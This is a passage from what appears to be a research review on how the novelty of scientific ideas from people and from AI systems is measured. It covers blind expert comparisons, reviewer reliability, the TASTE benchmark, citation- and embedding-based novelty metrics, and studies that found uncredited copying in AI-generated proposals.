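More senior judges saw no clear difference in how interesting they found human ideas and those from a newer model. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2026), seven experienced doctoral students wrote 148 ideas for six research group leaders in physics-related fields. GPT-5.2 wrote another 160 from the same kind of material, which was a set of articles by two researchers and a pair of scientific concepts to combine. The group leaders rated how interesting each idea was from 1 to 5, without knowing its source. The human ideas averaged 2.47 and GPT-5.2's averaged 2.58. Ideas that the much older GPT-4 had written for the same six people averaged 2.50. Each average had a standard error of more than 0.1, so the differences are too small to show that either people or AI, or either of the two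 models, produced more interesting ideas.

An expert can find a new idea boring, so interest is not the same as novelty. The tie is also not much of an achievement for GPT-5.2, because the writers had ten minutes per idea and no internet access, while the model could draw on everything it had learned in training.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) avoided two of the problems with the Stanford design. Experts supplied the title, background and goal of eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did three AI models from 2025. Each AI plan came from a single attempt, with no selection, and the template kept every method section under 300 words. Four senior physicists then rated the plans blind. The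 human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51.

The experts had fixed the idea in advance, so this tests planning rather than novelty, but it also shows how much the human effort matters. The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, and the AI's lead was largest where the human plan was weakest. The correlation between the human plan's score and the AI's lead was −0.95, though some of that is automatic because the lead is calculated by subtracting the human score. The worst human plan, on black holes and gravitational waves, scored only 2.4, and with eight projects one poor plan can shift the comparison. The same could happen in any study that pays people for a few hours' work and treats the result as a measure of human ability.

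### A harder human standard

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with research that people had thought worth publishing. Six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals in four areas of computer science. Eleven reviewers then rated 96 of these proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which were which. The reviewers did not score novelty, but they did score contribution, the nearest measure, on which the papers averaged 54 out of 100 and the AI proposals 45. The papers also scored higher on overall rating (49 to 39) and expected success (71 to 50).

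Ratings varied widely among the six models. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest, had an overall rating of only 22.5. Without it, the AI average for contribution rises to about 51, close to the papers' 54. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 64 on contribution, above the papers, but this was based on only about 16 proposals. Every model trailed the papers in expected success, and the papers' lead over the AI average is still about 17 points without Llama. None of the six models was among the strongest available, so a better model might have narrowed the gap.

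Published papers are a demanding and arguably unfair standard. Researchers have usually tested an idea before publishing it and abandoned others that failed, so reviewers would naturally expect the published ideas to succeed. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, whereas experts in the Stanford study's small test did no better than chance at telling AI ideas from human ones. Reviewers may give a proposal a lower score because they suspect it came from an AI, or the weaknesses that lower its score may also be what makes them suspect it.

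Many researchers will use AI as an assistant, so it also matters how people's ideas with AI compare with their ideas without it. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, had 35 student teams write one-page proposals and revise them a week later, some with AI and some without. Human reviewers found no significant difference in quality between the two groups' proposals, and revision improved both. But the groups worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so differences in question difficulty could have hidden an effect.

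### Studies with only AI ideas

Some of the largest expert studies can't establish whether AI ideas are more novel than human ones because they include no human ideas. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* tested a Google system in which several AI agents refine hypotheses together. Across 11 research goals, specialists gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty, higher than three general-purpose models. Their preference for it was less clear, with an average rank of 2.36 out of four, where random ordering would give 2.5.

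The system around a model can matter as much as the model. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 blind choices between pairs of AI proposals from 105 computer scientists and converted them into Elo ratings. GPT-5.1 came first. One set of procedures for reasoning and revision raised DeepSeek V3.2 by 177 points, enough to win about 73% of comparisons with the same model working alone. Every other set they tried with that model lowered its rating. The Stanford result comes from one system, and a different one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have done better or worse against the same 49 people.

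*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, with 6,749 scientists taking part. The researchers took recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and had an LLM extract the puzzle each paper addressed, without the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 models, none newer than 2025, proposed their own hypotheses, and each paper's authors rated five of them.

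The title claims that AI fails to "diverge" and to "negate", and the evidence is stronger for the second claim. To "negate" here means to propose a null hypothesis, which states that there is no effect or relationship. People seldom did this in their papers, and every model did it even less often. As for whether AI fails to "diverge", models without a reasoning stage produced hypotheses that closely resembled each other, but the hypotheses from reasoning models varied more, and Bao and colleagues say that no robust conclusion is possible about how those compare with people's. Today's leading models all reason before they answer, so the claim that AI fails to "diverge" may not apply to them.

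The ratings also suggest why an AI idea might strike experts as novel. The more a hypothesis resembled the scientist's own, the less novel, but more feasible and more likely to be true, the scientist thought it was. On a nine-point scale, an increase of 0.1 in embedding similarity went with ratings about 0.3 points lower for novelty, 0.2 points higher for feasibility and 0.3 points higher for probability. Probability counted more than twice as much as novelty in which hypotheses the scientists would adopt. Something similar may have happened at Stanford, where the AI ideas scored higher for novelty and perhaps slightly lower for feasibility. Ideas unlike those researchers would propose themselves may seem both newer and riskier to them, whether or not the ideas are good.

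## How reliable are expert ratings of ideas?

How novel an idea looks depends partly on who reads it. To measure disagreement among reviewers, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half agreed about which were good and bad. Over 20 repetitions, the two halves agreed an average of 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

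Reviewers agree more about finished papers than about ideas. On the same measure, Si and colleagues report 66.0% for an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference where two committees independently reviewed the same papers, and 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to ICLR 2024. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, and the second half of the reviewers only has to place each idea or paper above or below the middle, the correlations are about 0.1 for ideas, 0.3 for the NeurIPS papers and 0.4 for the ICLR papers.

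Si and colleagues think agreement was lower in their study because the reviewers had no experimental results to look at. The ideas were also fairly similar, since they all concerned prompting and followed one template, which made them harder to rank consistently. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because the reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea was not new. The reviewers were also as confident as the ICLR reviewers, at 3.7 out of 5, so their confidence did not predict how often they would agree.

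Reviewers' overall scores correlated most strongly with their scores for excitement (0.854), followed by novelty (0.725) and expected effectiveness (0.642), and only weakly with feasibility (0.097). Funding decisions based on the overall scores would therefore mainly reflect how exciting reviewers found the ideas.

### How many reviews does an idea need?

Reliability, which the intraclass correlation estimates, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the ideas themselves. The Stanford figures allow a rough calculation for novelty. Single scores for the human ideas had a standard deviation of 1.79. Each idea had about 2.4 reviews, and the averages of these had a standard deviation of 1.26. If the reviewers had scored at random, the averages would have had a standard deviation of about 1.16 (1.79/√2.4), only slightly less than the actual figure.

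Let T be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) due to the ideas, and E the variance due to everything else. A single score has a variance of T + E, and an average of n reviews has a variance of T + E/n. For the human ideas, with 119 reviews of 49 ideas, n is 2.43:

T + E = 1.79² = 3.20

T + E/2.43 = 1.26² = 1.59

This gives a T of about 0.46, so the reliability of one review is 0.46/3.20, or about 0.14. The table shows the same calculation for all three sets of ideas.

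| Ideas | Spread of single scores | Spread of idea averages | Spread expected from random scores | Reliability of one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.79 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| AI | 1.76 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 0.32 |
| AI, picked by a human | 1.66 | 1.07 | 1.11 | about 0 |

If one review has a reliability of r, the average of k reviews has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Average ratings would need about 24 reviews per human idea and about 9 per AI idea to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target. At the study's rate of $25 per review, 24 reviews would cost $600, twice what each writer received for the idea. They would take about 13 hours, compared with the 5.5 hours the average writer spent on an idea.

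These numbers are very rough. The calculation treats every idea as having the same number of reviews, and it gives the hand-picked ideas a figure slightly below zero, which is impossible for a true reliability. The difference between 0.14 and 0.32 could easily be chance. Si and colleagues fitted a fuller statistical model to all three sets together and estimated a variance of 0.41 between ideas and 0.80 between reviewers. An idea's score therefore depended more on whether its reviewers were generally harsh or lenient than on the idea. A variance of 0.41 between ideas implies a reliability of about 0.14, so the 0.32 for AI ideas is probably too high.

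Ratings of grant proposals are similarly noisy. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had researchers at a medical school rate 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. Each of the 142 researchers scored the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10. Differences between proposals accounted for 26% of the variation in scores, but some of that would arise by chance. After correcting for chance, a single rating had a reliability of about 0.2, while the average of a proposal's roughly 14 ratings had a reliability of nearly 0.8.

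The choice of reviewers still matters with a panel that large. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores were about one point higher when a proposal was far from the evaluator's expertise than when it was close. They suggest that specialists notice more flaws.

Unreliable ratings can still be used to compare groups of ideas. In the Stanford study, a single human idea's average novelty score had a typical error of about 1.1 points, while the ideas' true scores had a spread of only about 0.7. The $1,000 bonuses for the five best-scoring human ideas therefore depended partly on chance. But averaging over 49 ideas cancels most of the error, and the AI ideas' lead of 0.76 points had a standard error of only about 0.27.

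### Does discussion help?

*TASTE*, a benchmark that Anthropic published in August 2026, measures how well AI models can predict which research proposals experts prefer. While building it, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) also checked whether experts agree more after talking to each other. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three proposals for each of 45 questions in AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

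Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. This separation matters because two people who talk often end up agreeing, whether or not they are right. Agreement between the pairs was 53% before discussion, barely better than guessing. After discussion, it was 68% among researchers who said they were strongly confident.

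Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which went from 53% to 49% across all levels of confidence. Confidence alone didn't help much either, since strongly confident researchers agreed only 59% of the time before discussion. The 68% comes from 65 of the 353 comparisons, so it could easily be ten points too high or too low, and it leaves out more than four-fifths of the judgements.

The recorded discussions also show why experts disagree. Baig and colleagues used an LLM to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct these problems. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently.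 Only an experiment can settle whether a technique generalizes, and there may be no right answer about how much novelty should count.

Noise this large can also hide a difference between groups of proposals. In a separate comparison without discussion, the researchers preferred AI proposals to paraphrased human ones about half the time, and they agreed with each other only about half the time. If their choices were close to random, the AI and human proposals would have tied even if one group was much better.

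### The TASTE benchmark

To build the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40. This left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in 77% of comparisons. That figure depends on which pairs were dropped to enforce the limit, and other choices gave figures from 70% to 82%.

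The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. All of these were out by July 2026, and stronger models have been released since. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. The 19 models averaged 52%, and if they had all been guessing independently, the best would probably have scored close to 60% by luck. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, which is some evidence of real skill.

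The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers, unlike the models, had discussed the proposals. Four proposals also appear in ten pairs each, and excluding them leaves only 52 pairs, on which Fable 5 scores 62% and the researchers about 70%. When Fable 5 could see the questions, it was right 69% of the time on the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, but only 31% of the time on the 18 pairs written for the same question. Hiding the question raised the latter figure to 47%. The models seem to have made some errors by favouring proposals that answered the question well, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this.

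Selecting only the clearest cases makes the answers more reliable but the task less realistic. In the full data, 72% of scores were a 2 or a 3, but the benchmark includes no choices between a 2 and a 3. A funder with several decent proposals mostly faces close decisions of this kind. The answers also reflect the taste of a few people. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences and another 27, while four of the ten researchers supplied none.

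The selection might also remove the most original proposals, since experts have less earlier work to compare them with and may be less confident about them. The grant study gives some reason to doubt this, because scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for the others.

### Do reviewers penalize new ideas?

Reviewers could agree about a novel idea and still undervalue it. Boudreau and colleagues tested for this with a measure of novelty independent of the evaluators' opinions. A librarian assigned standard medical keywords to each proposal, and novelty was the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million articles. After adjustments for topic, the author's publication record and features such as length, the most novel proposal had an expected score 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth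 of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Without the adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so there may have been no penalty. The adjusted figure is based on 689 ratings of roughly 50 proposals and adjusts for individual keywords, which also determine the novelty measure. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments remove misleading differences between proposals, and they found that adding more adjustments did not shrink the penalty. But they can't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

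Journals show the opposite pattern. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. They measured novelty by how unusual the combination of journals in a manuscript's reference list was. According to Wadley's article for the University of Michigan, *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022), the data covered 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 physical-science journals. Wadley also reports that reviewers did not disagree more about the more novel manuscripts.

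The advantage varies between journals. An earlier version of the study, also called *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, compared a leading life-sciences journal with a middle-ranking one. At the leading journal, the most novel fifth of submissions were 18.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. The middle-ranking journal showed no clear preference for or against novelty.

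A penalty for novel proposals could still exist despite these results, because a manuscript usually reports finished work, and researchers whose novel ideas failed may never have submitted one. Teplitskiy also warns that novel ideas may be at a disadvantage at earlier stages. The grant study is therefore the closer comparison for research ideas, though its evidence of a penalty is fragile.

Novel papers may not be recognized quickly even after a journal accepts them. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers tended to appear in journals with a lower than expected impact factor (a measure of how often a journal is cited). Researchers in other fields cited these papers more than usual, but those in the papers' own fields did not. A panel drawn only from an idea's own field might therefore underrate it.

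The Stanford reviewers gave higher overall scores to ideas they considered novel, but this doesn't show that they rewarded actual novelty, because the same person gave both scores and reviewers can misjudge novelty, as they did with SRUQ. TASTE offers a slightly more independent check. Baig and colleagues had five models judge which proposal in each pair was newer relative to the literature, and these judgments correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. The researchers also tended to prefer proposals that the models rated as harder to carry out. So they seem to have liked new and ambitious ideas, to the extent that the models' novelty judgments were accurate.

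### Does it matter if reviewers know that an AI wrote the idea?

The best way to measure how authorship labels affect reviewers' scores would be to give reviewers identical proposals and randomly tell some that the author was a person and others that it was an AI. None of the studies of research ideas discussed so far did this. Most hid the author, which keeps a label from affecting the scores but also makes it impossible to measure the label's effect.

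The instructions given to the researchers in TASTE said that Claude had written the proposals. On the scoring scale, a 1 meant a typical LLM idea and a 5 meant the work of an experienced full-time researcher, and the average score was about 2.5. Knowing that an AI had written the proposals may have lowered the scores, but there were no human-written proposals to compare them with. It probably had less effect on the choice between two proposals, since both came from an AI, though some may have sounded more like an AI than others. The instructions warned the researchers not to judge proposals on that.

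Baig and colleagues also describe a small trial from December 2025, in which they entered two AI proposals, chosen from 40, in the first round of selection for a research fellowship. The proposals competed with others from professional researchers, and the judges did not notice that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Prejudice against AI can't explain the last place, but a different panel might have ranked both proposals quite differently.

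## How can one check whether an idea already exists in the literature?

A literature search doesn't depend on what one expert has read and remembers, and a computer can run it on thousands of ideas. The oldest automatic measures use only a paper's list of references.

### Unusual combinations of references

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. They assumed that new ideas often combine existing knowledge in unusual ways, and that a paper's references reveal what it combines. For every pair of journals, they counted how often papers published in the same year cited both. A computer then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same, to find how often each pair would occur by chance. The z-score compares the two counts:

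z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose papers cite two journals together 40 times in a year, while the shuffled citations give an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 12. The z-score is −5, so the pair is much rarer than chance would predict. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

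A paper's median z-score measures how conventional its combinations of references are overall, and its 10th percentile reflects the more unusual ones. In the 1990s, fewer than 3% of papers had a median below 0, but about 41% had a 10th percentile below 0. The papers most likely to become highly cited were very conventional overall but included some unusual combinations. About 9% of them were among the most-cited 5% of all papers, compared with 2% of papers that had neither quality. This links unusual combinations to influence, but influential papers aren't necessarily novel.

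Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, compared such scores with experts' opinions of 23,206 biomedical papers. The experts had recommended the papers on a website, F1000Prime, and could add labels such as "new finding" or "confirmation". Bornmann and colleagues used a revised version of the Uzzi score, which starts from how common each pair of journals is:

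commonness = (pairs citing both journals × all pairs) / (pairs citing the first × pairs citing the second)

If there are a million pairs of references, of which 2,000 include the first journal, 5,000 include the second and 2 include both, the commonness is 0.2. The novelty score is the negative logarithm of the paper's 10th-percentile commonness, so a 10th-percentile commonness of 0.2 gives a score of 1.61.

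This score mostly matched the experts' labels. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher had 7% more "new finding" labels, 29% more for technical advances and 59% more for new drug targets, but 13% fewer for confirming earlier results. However, the statistical models explained very little of the variation between papers, so the score is of little use for judging any single paper.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan proposed a different score, which counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Each new pair adds more to the score if the two journals are seldom cited alongside the same other journals:

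W = Σ (1 − cosᵢⱼ), summed over the new pairs

The cosine measures how similar the two journals' citation patterns are. The score did not match the experts' labels well, and papers with higher scores had slightly fewer "new finding" labels. But Bornmann and colleagues report scores as low as −152.86, which is impossible under this formula because a cosine can't exceed 1. There may be an error in the calculation, so the poor result is not strong evidence against the measure. The score also can't be calculated when a paper comes out, because a new pair of journals only counts if another paper cites both within the next three years.

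Neither score suits research ideas. The template in the Stanford study had no field for references, and an ideation system could easily raise its score by adding a few unusual references.

### Distance from earlier papers

Embeddings work on any text, even without references. The simplest embedding measure of novelty is 1 minus the idea's similarity to the closest earlier paper. *Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared this measure with the experts' novelty scores for 93 ideas from the Stanford study. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the ideas instead of their exact scores, was between 0.12 and 0.36, depending on the embedding model.

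A single embedding mixes everything in a text, so two papers on the same topic can look similar even if their methods have nothing in common. Liu and colleagues therefore trained three embedding models on 259,340 papers about AI, one each for problems, methods and findings. To score an idea, an LLM first splits it into separate statements. A program then finds the closest earlier match for each statement within the relevant category. (For an idea, the third category covers what it is expected to contribute.)

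novelty = 1 − Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here, s is a statement's similarity to its closest match, and w is a weight that is larger for statements connected to many others. Suppose an idea has a central method with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 2, and a minor detail with a similarity of 0.3 and a weight of 0.5. Its novelty is 0.22. With equal weights it would be 0.40, because the unusual detail would count as much as the familiar method.

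This method's correlation with the experts' scores was 0.384, almost the same as the 0.385 for GPT-5 Mini, which simply rated the ideas using the reviewers' scoring guide. GPT-5.2 reached 0.459. With 93 ideas, each figure could be off by almost 0.2, so the study doesn't establish which method is best. This method's main advantage is that it identifies the closest earlier work for each part of an idea.

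Liu and colleagues argue that their ordinary correlation of 0.37 is close to the practical maximum because experts agree so little. Two reviewers of the same idea differed by 1.8 points on average. But the method was compared with averages of two or three reviews, which are less noisy than single reviews. Based on the reliability estimates for the Stanford reviews, a perfect measure of what reviewers think on average would have a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with these averages.

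Closer agreement with these reviewers would not always be an improvement either, because correctly tracing SRUQ to the paper by Lin and colleagues would lower a checker's agreement with them.

The method can also miss old ideas that appear under new names. One proposal applied "probabilistic opinion pooling", a standard technique from statistics, to answering questions from conflicting sources. The experts rated its novelty 5.67, and the method rated it 9.79. The older literature calls the technique "linear opinion pooling", and the closest work the search found was a 2015 paper on combining belief functions.

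### A literature-based checker, step by step

Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built a system called the Idea Novelty Checker, which combines embeddings with an LLM that reads the closest papers. It works in three steps:

1. Retrieve. An LLM turns the idea into keywords and possible paper titles and looks these up in Semantic Scholar. A second search uses the whole idea to find similar passages of about 500 words, which can turn up papers that use different keywords. If the idea grew out of particular papers, the system also collects work related to those.
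2. Rerank. Embeddings narrow the collection to the 100 most similar papers. An LLM then ranks these by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. Papers that match in every respect come first, followed by those with the same application and purpose. The top ten go on to the next step.
3. Compare. An LLM reads the idea, the titles and abstracts of the ten papers, and 15 examples that experts have already labelled. It then decides whether the idea is novel and explains why, referring to specific papers.

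An idea counts as novel if it differs from all ten papers it is compared with in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a unique way, or applies them in a new area. This definition is generous, because a copy of an existing method would count as novel if it came with a new way of testing it.

This is the checker mentioned earlier, which agreed with experts on 26 of 32 ideas (81%, with a kappa of 0.59). The experts were Shahid and Radensky, whose kappa with each other was 0.68 on a similar set of ideas. They had also labelled the examples shown to the LLM, and most of the ideas came from a single ideation system, so the checker might do worse on ideas from other sources or when compared with other experts' labels.

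The Idea Novelty Checker had only a tiny lead over the best alternative, the novelty prompt from the Stanford study run on the same model, GPT-4o, which was right on 25 of the 32 ideas. The same prompt was right on only 18 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model the Stanford study used. In a later controlled study, simple prompts did better than the Idea Novelty Checker.

The test of 32 ideas also left out the search, because every system received the same ten papers that Shahid and Radensky had used to decide on the labels. A second test included the search and used 58 ideas known not to be novel, 45 of them taken from published papers. The full system recognized 90% of the 58 as not novel. This share fell to 14% when the LLM ranked papers by general relevance instead of by purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application, and to 5% with a keyword search alone.

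Zhang and colleagues point out that the test included no novel ideas, so these percentages don't measure overall accuracy. A checker that called every idea old would have scored 100%. But the drop from 90% to 14% does show that the verdicts are fragile, because the two versions shared about eight of their ten papers. Changing one or two papers, or their order, may be enough to change the verdict.

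### Do the measures respond to earlier work?

Researchers usually test a novelty measure by comparing it with experts' scores. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* (Anajama, 2026) describes the largest such comparison, a contest in which 30 teams tried to predict experts' novelty ratings. More than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines. The winner was a German system called LENS, which uses an LLM to read each paper's full text and references.

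A system's novelty scores can agree fairly well with experts' even when the system doesn't check the relevant literature. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested several measures on conference papers that reviewers had rated either very high or very low for novelty. Most did badly, but scores from RAG-Novelty, an LLM-based system meant to compare a paper with related work, had a correlation of 0.69 with reviewers' scores for technical novelty. When Liu and Zhai replaced the summary of related work with one for another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68.

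RAG-Novelty seems to have measured a paper's quality from its title and abstract. Nearly all the papers with high novelty scores were accepted and nearly all those with low scores were rejected, so a method that measured quality well would also appear to measure novelty well. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone. The experts in the larger contest may also have given better papers higher novelty scores, and LENS's win doesn't rule this out.

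Liu and Zhai therefore designed a test that needs no expert scores. It keeps the paper the same and changes the earlier work it is compared with. Let s(P, C) be the novelty score of paper P compared with a collection C. Adding a copy of P to the collection should lower the score:

s(P, C + P) < s(P, C)

The score should also fall if the collection contains a paraphrase of the paper or of some of its claims. It should rise if the collection becomes less relevant and fall if the collection becomes more recent, since later work is more likely to contain the same ideas. The table shows how often the scores of four systems moved in the right direction. The distance measure uses embeddings to find the most similar paper, while NovaScore checks a paper's claims one by one. The AI Scientist, a system that writes entire papers, has an LLM search for related work and decide whether an idea is novel.

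| Change to the earlier work | Distance measure | NovaScore | AI Scientist | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 100% | 73% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase | 99% | 49% | 73% | 26% |
| Spread a quarter of the claims over other papers | 66% | 43% | 50% | 24% |
| Use papers from a distant field instead | 100% | 46% | 89% | 29% |
| Remove the papers it cites | 59% | 38% | 64% | 23% |
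| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | 42% | 31% | 40% | 17% |

A score that stays the same counts as a failure, which explains most of RAG-Novelty's low figures. The distance measure takes little compute and is almost perfect at finding copies and paraphrases, but it is much weaker when the overlap is spread over several papers. No system handled later papers well. The distance measure often gave a paper a higher novelty score against later work than against recent earlier work, perhaps because the field's language had changed.

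Another system, OpenNovelty, did much better at recognizing overlap. It compares a paper's contributions with earlier work and cites its evidence. In a smaller test on 100 papers, it identified every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases and about 77% of cases where the claims were spread over other papers. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. By contrast, the pairwise tournament used to select ideas in the Stanford study could not detect copying. When Liu and Zhai added a paraphrase of a paper, that paper's rank fell by about as much as when they added an unrelated paper.

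Artificial copies are easier to find than the overlaps reviewers complain about. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier paper. Adding the earlier paper to the comparison set lowered the distance measure's score in only 25% of cases, because the score depends on just the closest paper and the one the reviewer named was typically the eighth closest. Liu and Zhai estimate that averaging over the 20 closest papers would catch more than half of these cases.

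All the test papers were about AI, and each collection held only one or two thousand papers. Finding an overlap among the millions of papers in the full literature is much harder.

### Looking for copies

Gupta and Pruthi recruited 13 researchers in natural-language processing to search the literature for the ideas in 50 documents written by AI. Of these, 36 were new proposals produced with the Stanford study's code, four were examples the study had published, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist.

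The Stanford reviewers had rated a mixture of human and AI ideas for novelty, with no reason to suspect copying. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume that the documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. An expert looking for a source has a reason to keep searching even after an idea seems unfamiliar, when someone rating novelty could stop. The expert also has to name the earlier paper, so others can check the claim.

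The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant a significant portion of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. For each score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score according to their replies.

The sources' authors confirmed seven scores of 5 and five scores of 4, so 12 of the 50 documents (24%) were paraphrased or largely borrowed. Another six documents scored 4 or 5, but their sources' authors could not be reached. Including these raises the share to 36%. With only 50 documents, the 24% figure has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points.

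The published counts imply that the researchers whose work was allegedly copied ruled on 18 documents and rejected six of the accusations, lowering those scores to 2 or 3. If they had also rejected a third of the unconfirmed cases, the total would have been about 32%. These researchers may not be neutral, since people can be quick to see their own work in someone else's. But Gupta and Pruthi published the proposals and the experts' explanations, so readers can judge the matches for themselves.

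Other features of the design could have pushed the figure up or down. Experts who expect plagiarism may see it too readily. They also chose which three out of five new proposals to assess, and may have picked ones that looked familiar. But they had limited time and probably missed some sources. The examples the systems' developers chose did no better than the new proposals. Five of the 14 examples had confirmed scores of 4 or 5, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals.

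This study's most important omission is a comparison with human proposals. Reviewers in the Stanford study often called the human ideas small changes to known techniques, and many of those could also receive a score of 4. If experts had also found sources for 24% of human proposals, copying would be no more common in AI ideas than in human ones. This study therefore shows that reviewers can miss a lot of old material in AI proposals, but not that the Stanford result was wrong. To test that, experts would have to search equally hard for the sources of both kinds of proposal without knowing which were which.

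### Why did the plagiarism detectors fail?

To check for existing work, the Stanford system had Claude search Semantic Scholar and compare each proposal with the ten most similar papers. This check rejected only about 1% of proposals, and SRUQ was not among them. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, did not find the source of any of the confirmed cases. OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, suggested four or five related papers for each case but included the source only once.

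To find out what was going wrong, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 disguised copies of real papers. They then tested whether LLMs could recognize the copying when given the source, when searching for it, and when relying only on memory.

| Model | Source provided | With search | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 51% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 69% | 33% |

Both models were good at comparing two texts, so the main difficulty was finding the right paper to compare. Turnitin looks for matching text, and a reworded idea has little of it. Keyword searches have a similar problem. SRUQ uses "resonance graph" for what the original paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", so a search for the new term would probably miss the original. In a smaller test on 36 of the disguised copies, neither Turnitin nor OpenScholar caught any.

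Every document in these tests was a copy, so the tests didn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag an original proposal as copied. Both models date from 2024, and a current system that can search for longer and try many different search terms might find more of the sources.

### What a search can't prove

A search can prove that an idea is old by finding one match, but it can't prove that an idea is new, because a match might be in another field or language, in a book that nobody has scanned, or in a paper that uses different words. People have announced old results as AI discoveries.

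A search that finds no match is evidence that an idea is new, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the search finds a match when one exists. Suppose 240 of 1,000 ideas are old, the same share as in Gupta and Pruthi's study, and a checker catches 69% of them without rejecting any new ideas. It would miss about 75 old ideas, so roughly 9% of the ideas that passed would be old. The true share would probably be higher, because the 69% comes from deliberate copies of single papers, which should be easier to trace than ideas assembled from several sources.

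It therefore matters where someone searched, when, and in what terms.

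## Can language models judge novelty?

After a literature search, someone must still decide whether an idea differs enough from the papers found, and developers increasingly use a language model for this. Experts are slow, carrying ideas out is expensive, and simple measures such as embedding distance miss much of an idea's meaning. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* therefore describes LLM judges as a middle ground between these methods. They are also cheap. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 299 ideas three times each for $2.43, less than a cent per idea, while a single expert review in the Stanford study cost $25. LLM judges had already done well outside research, where GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences about chatbot conversations more than 80% of the time, according to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025).

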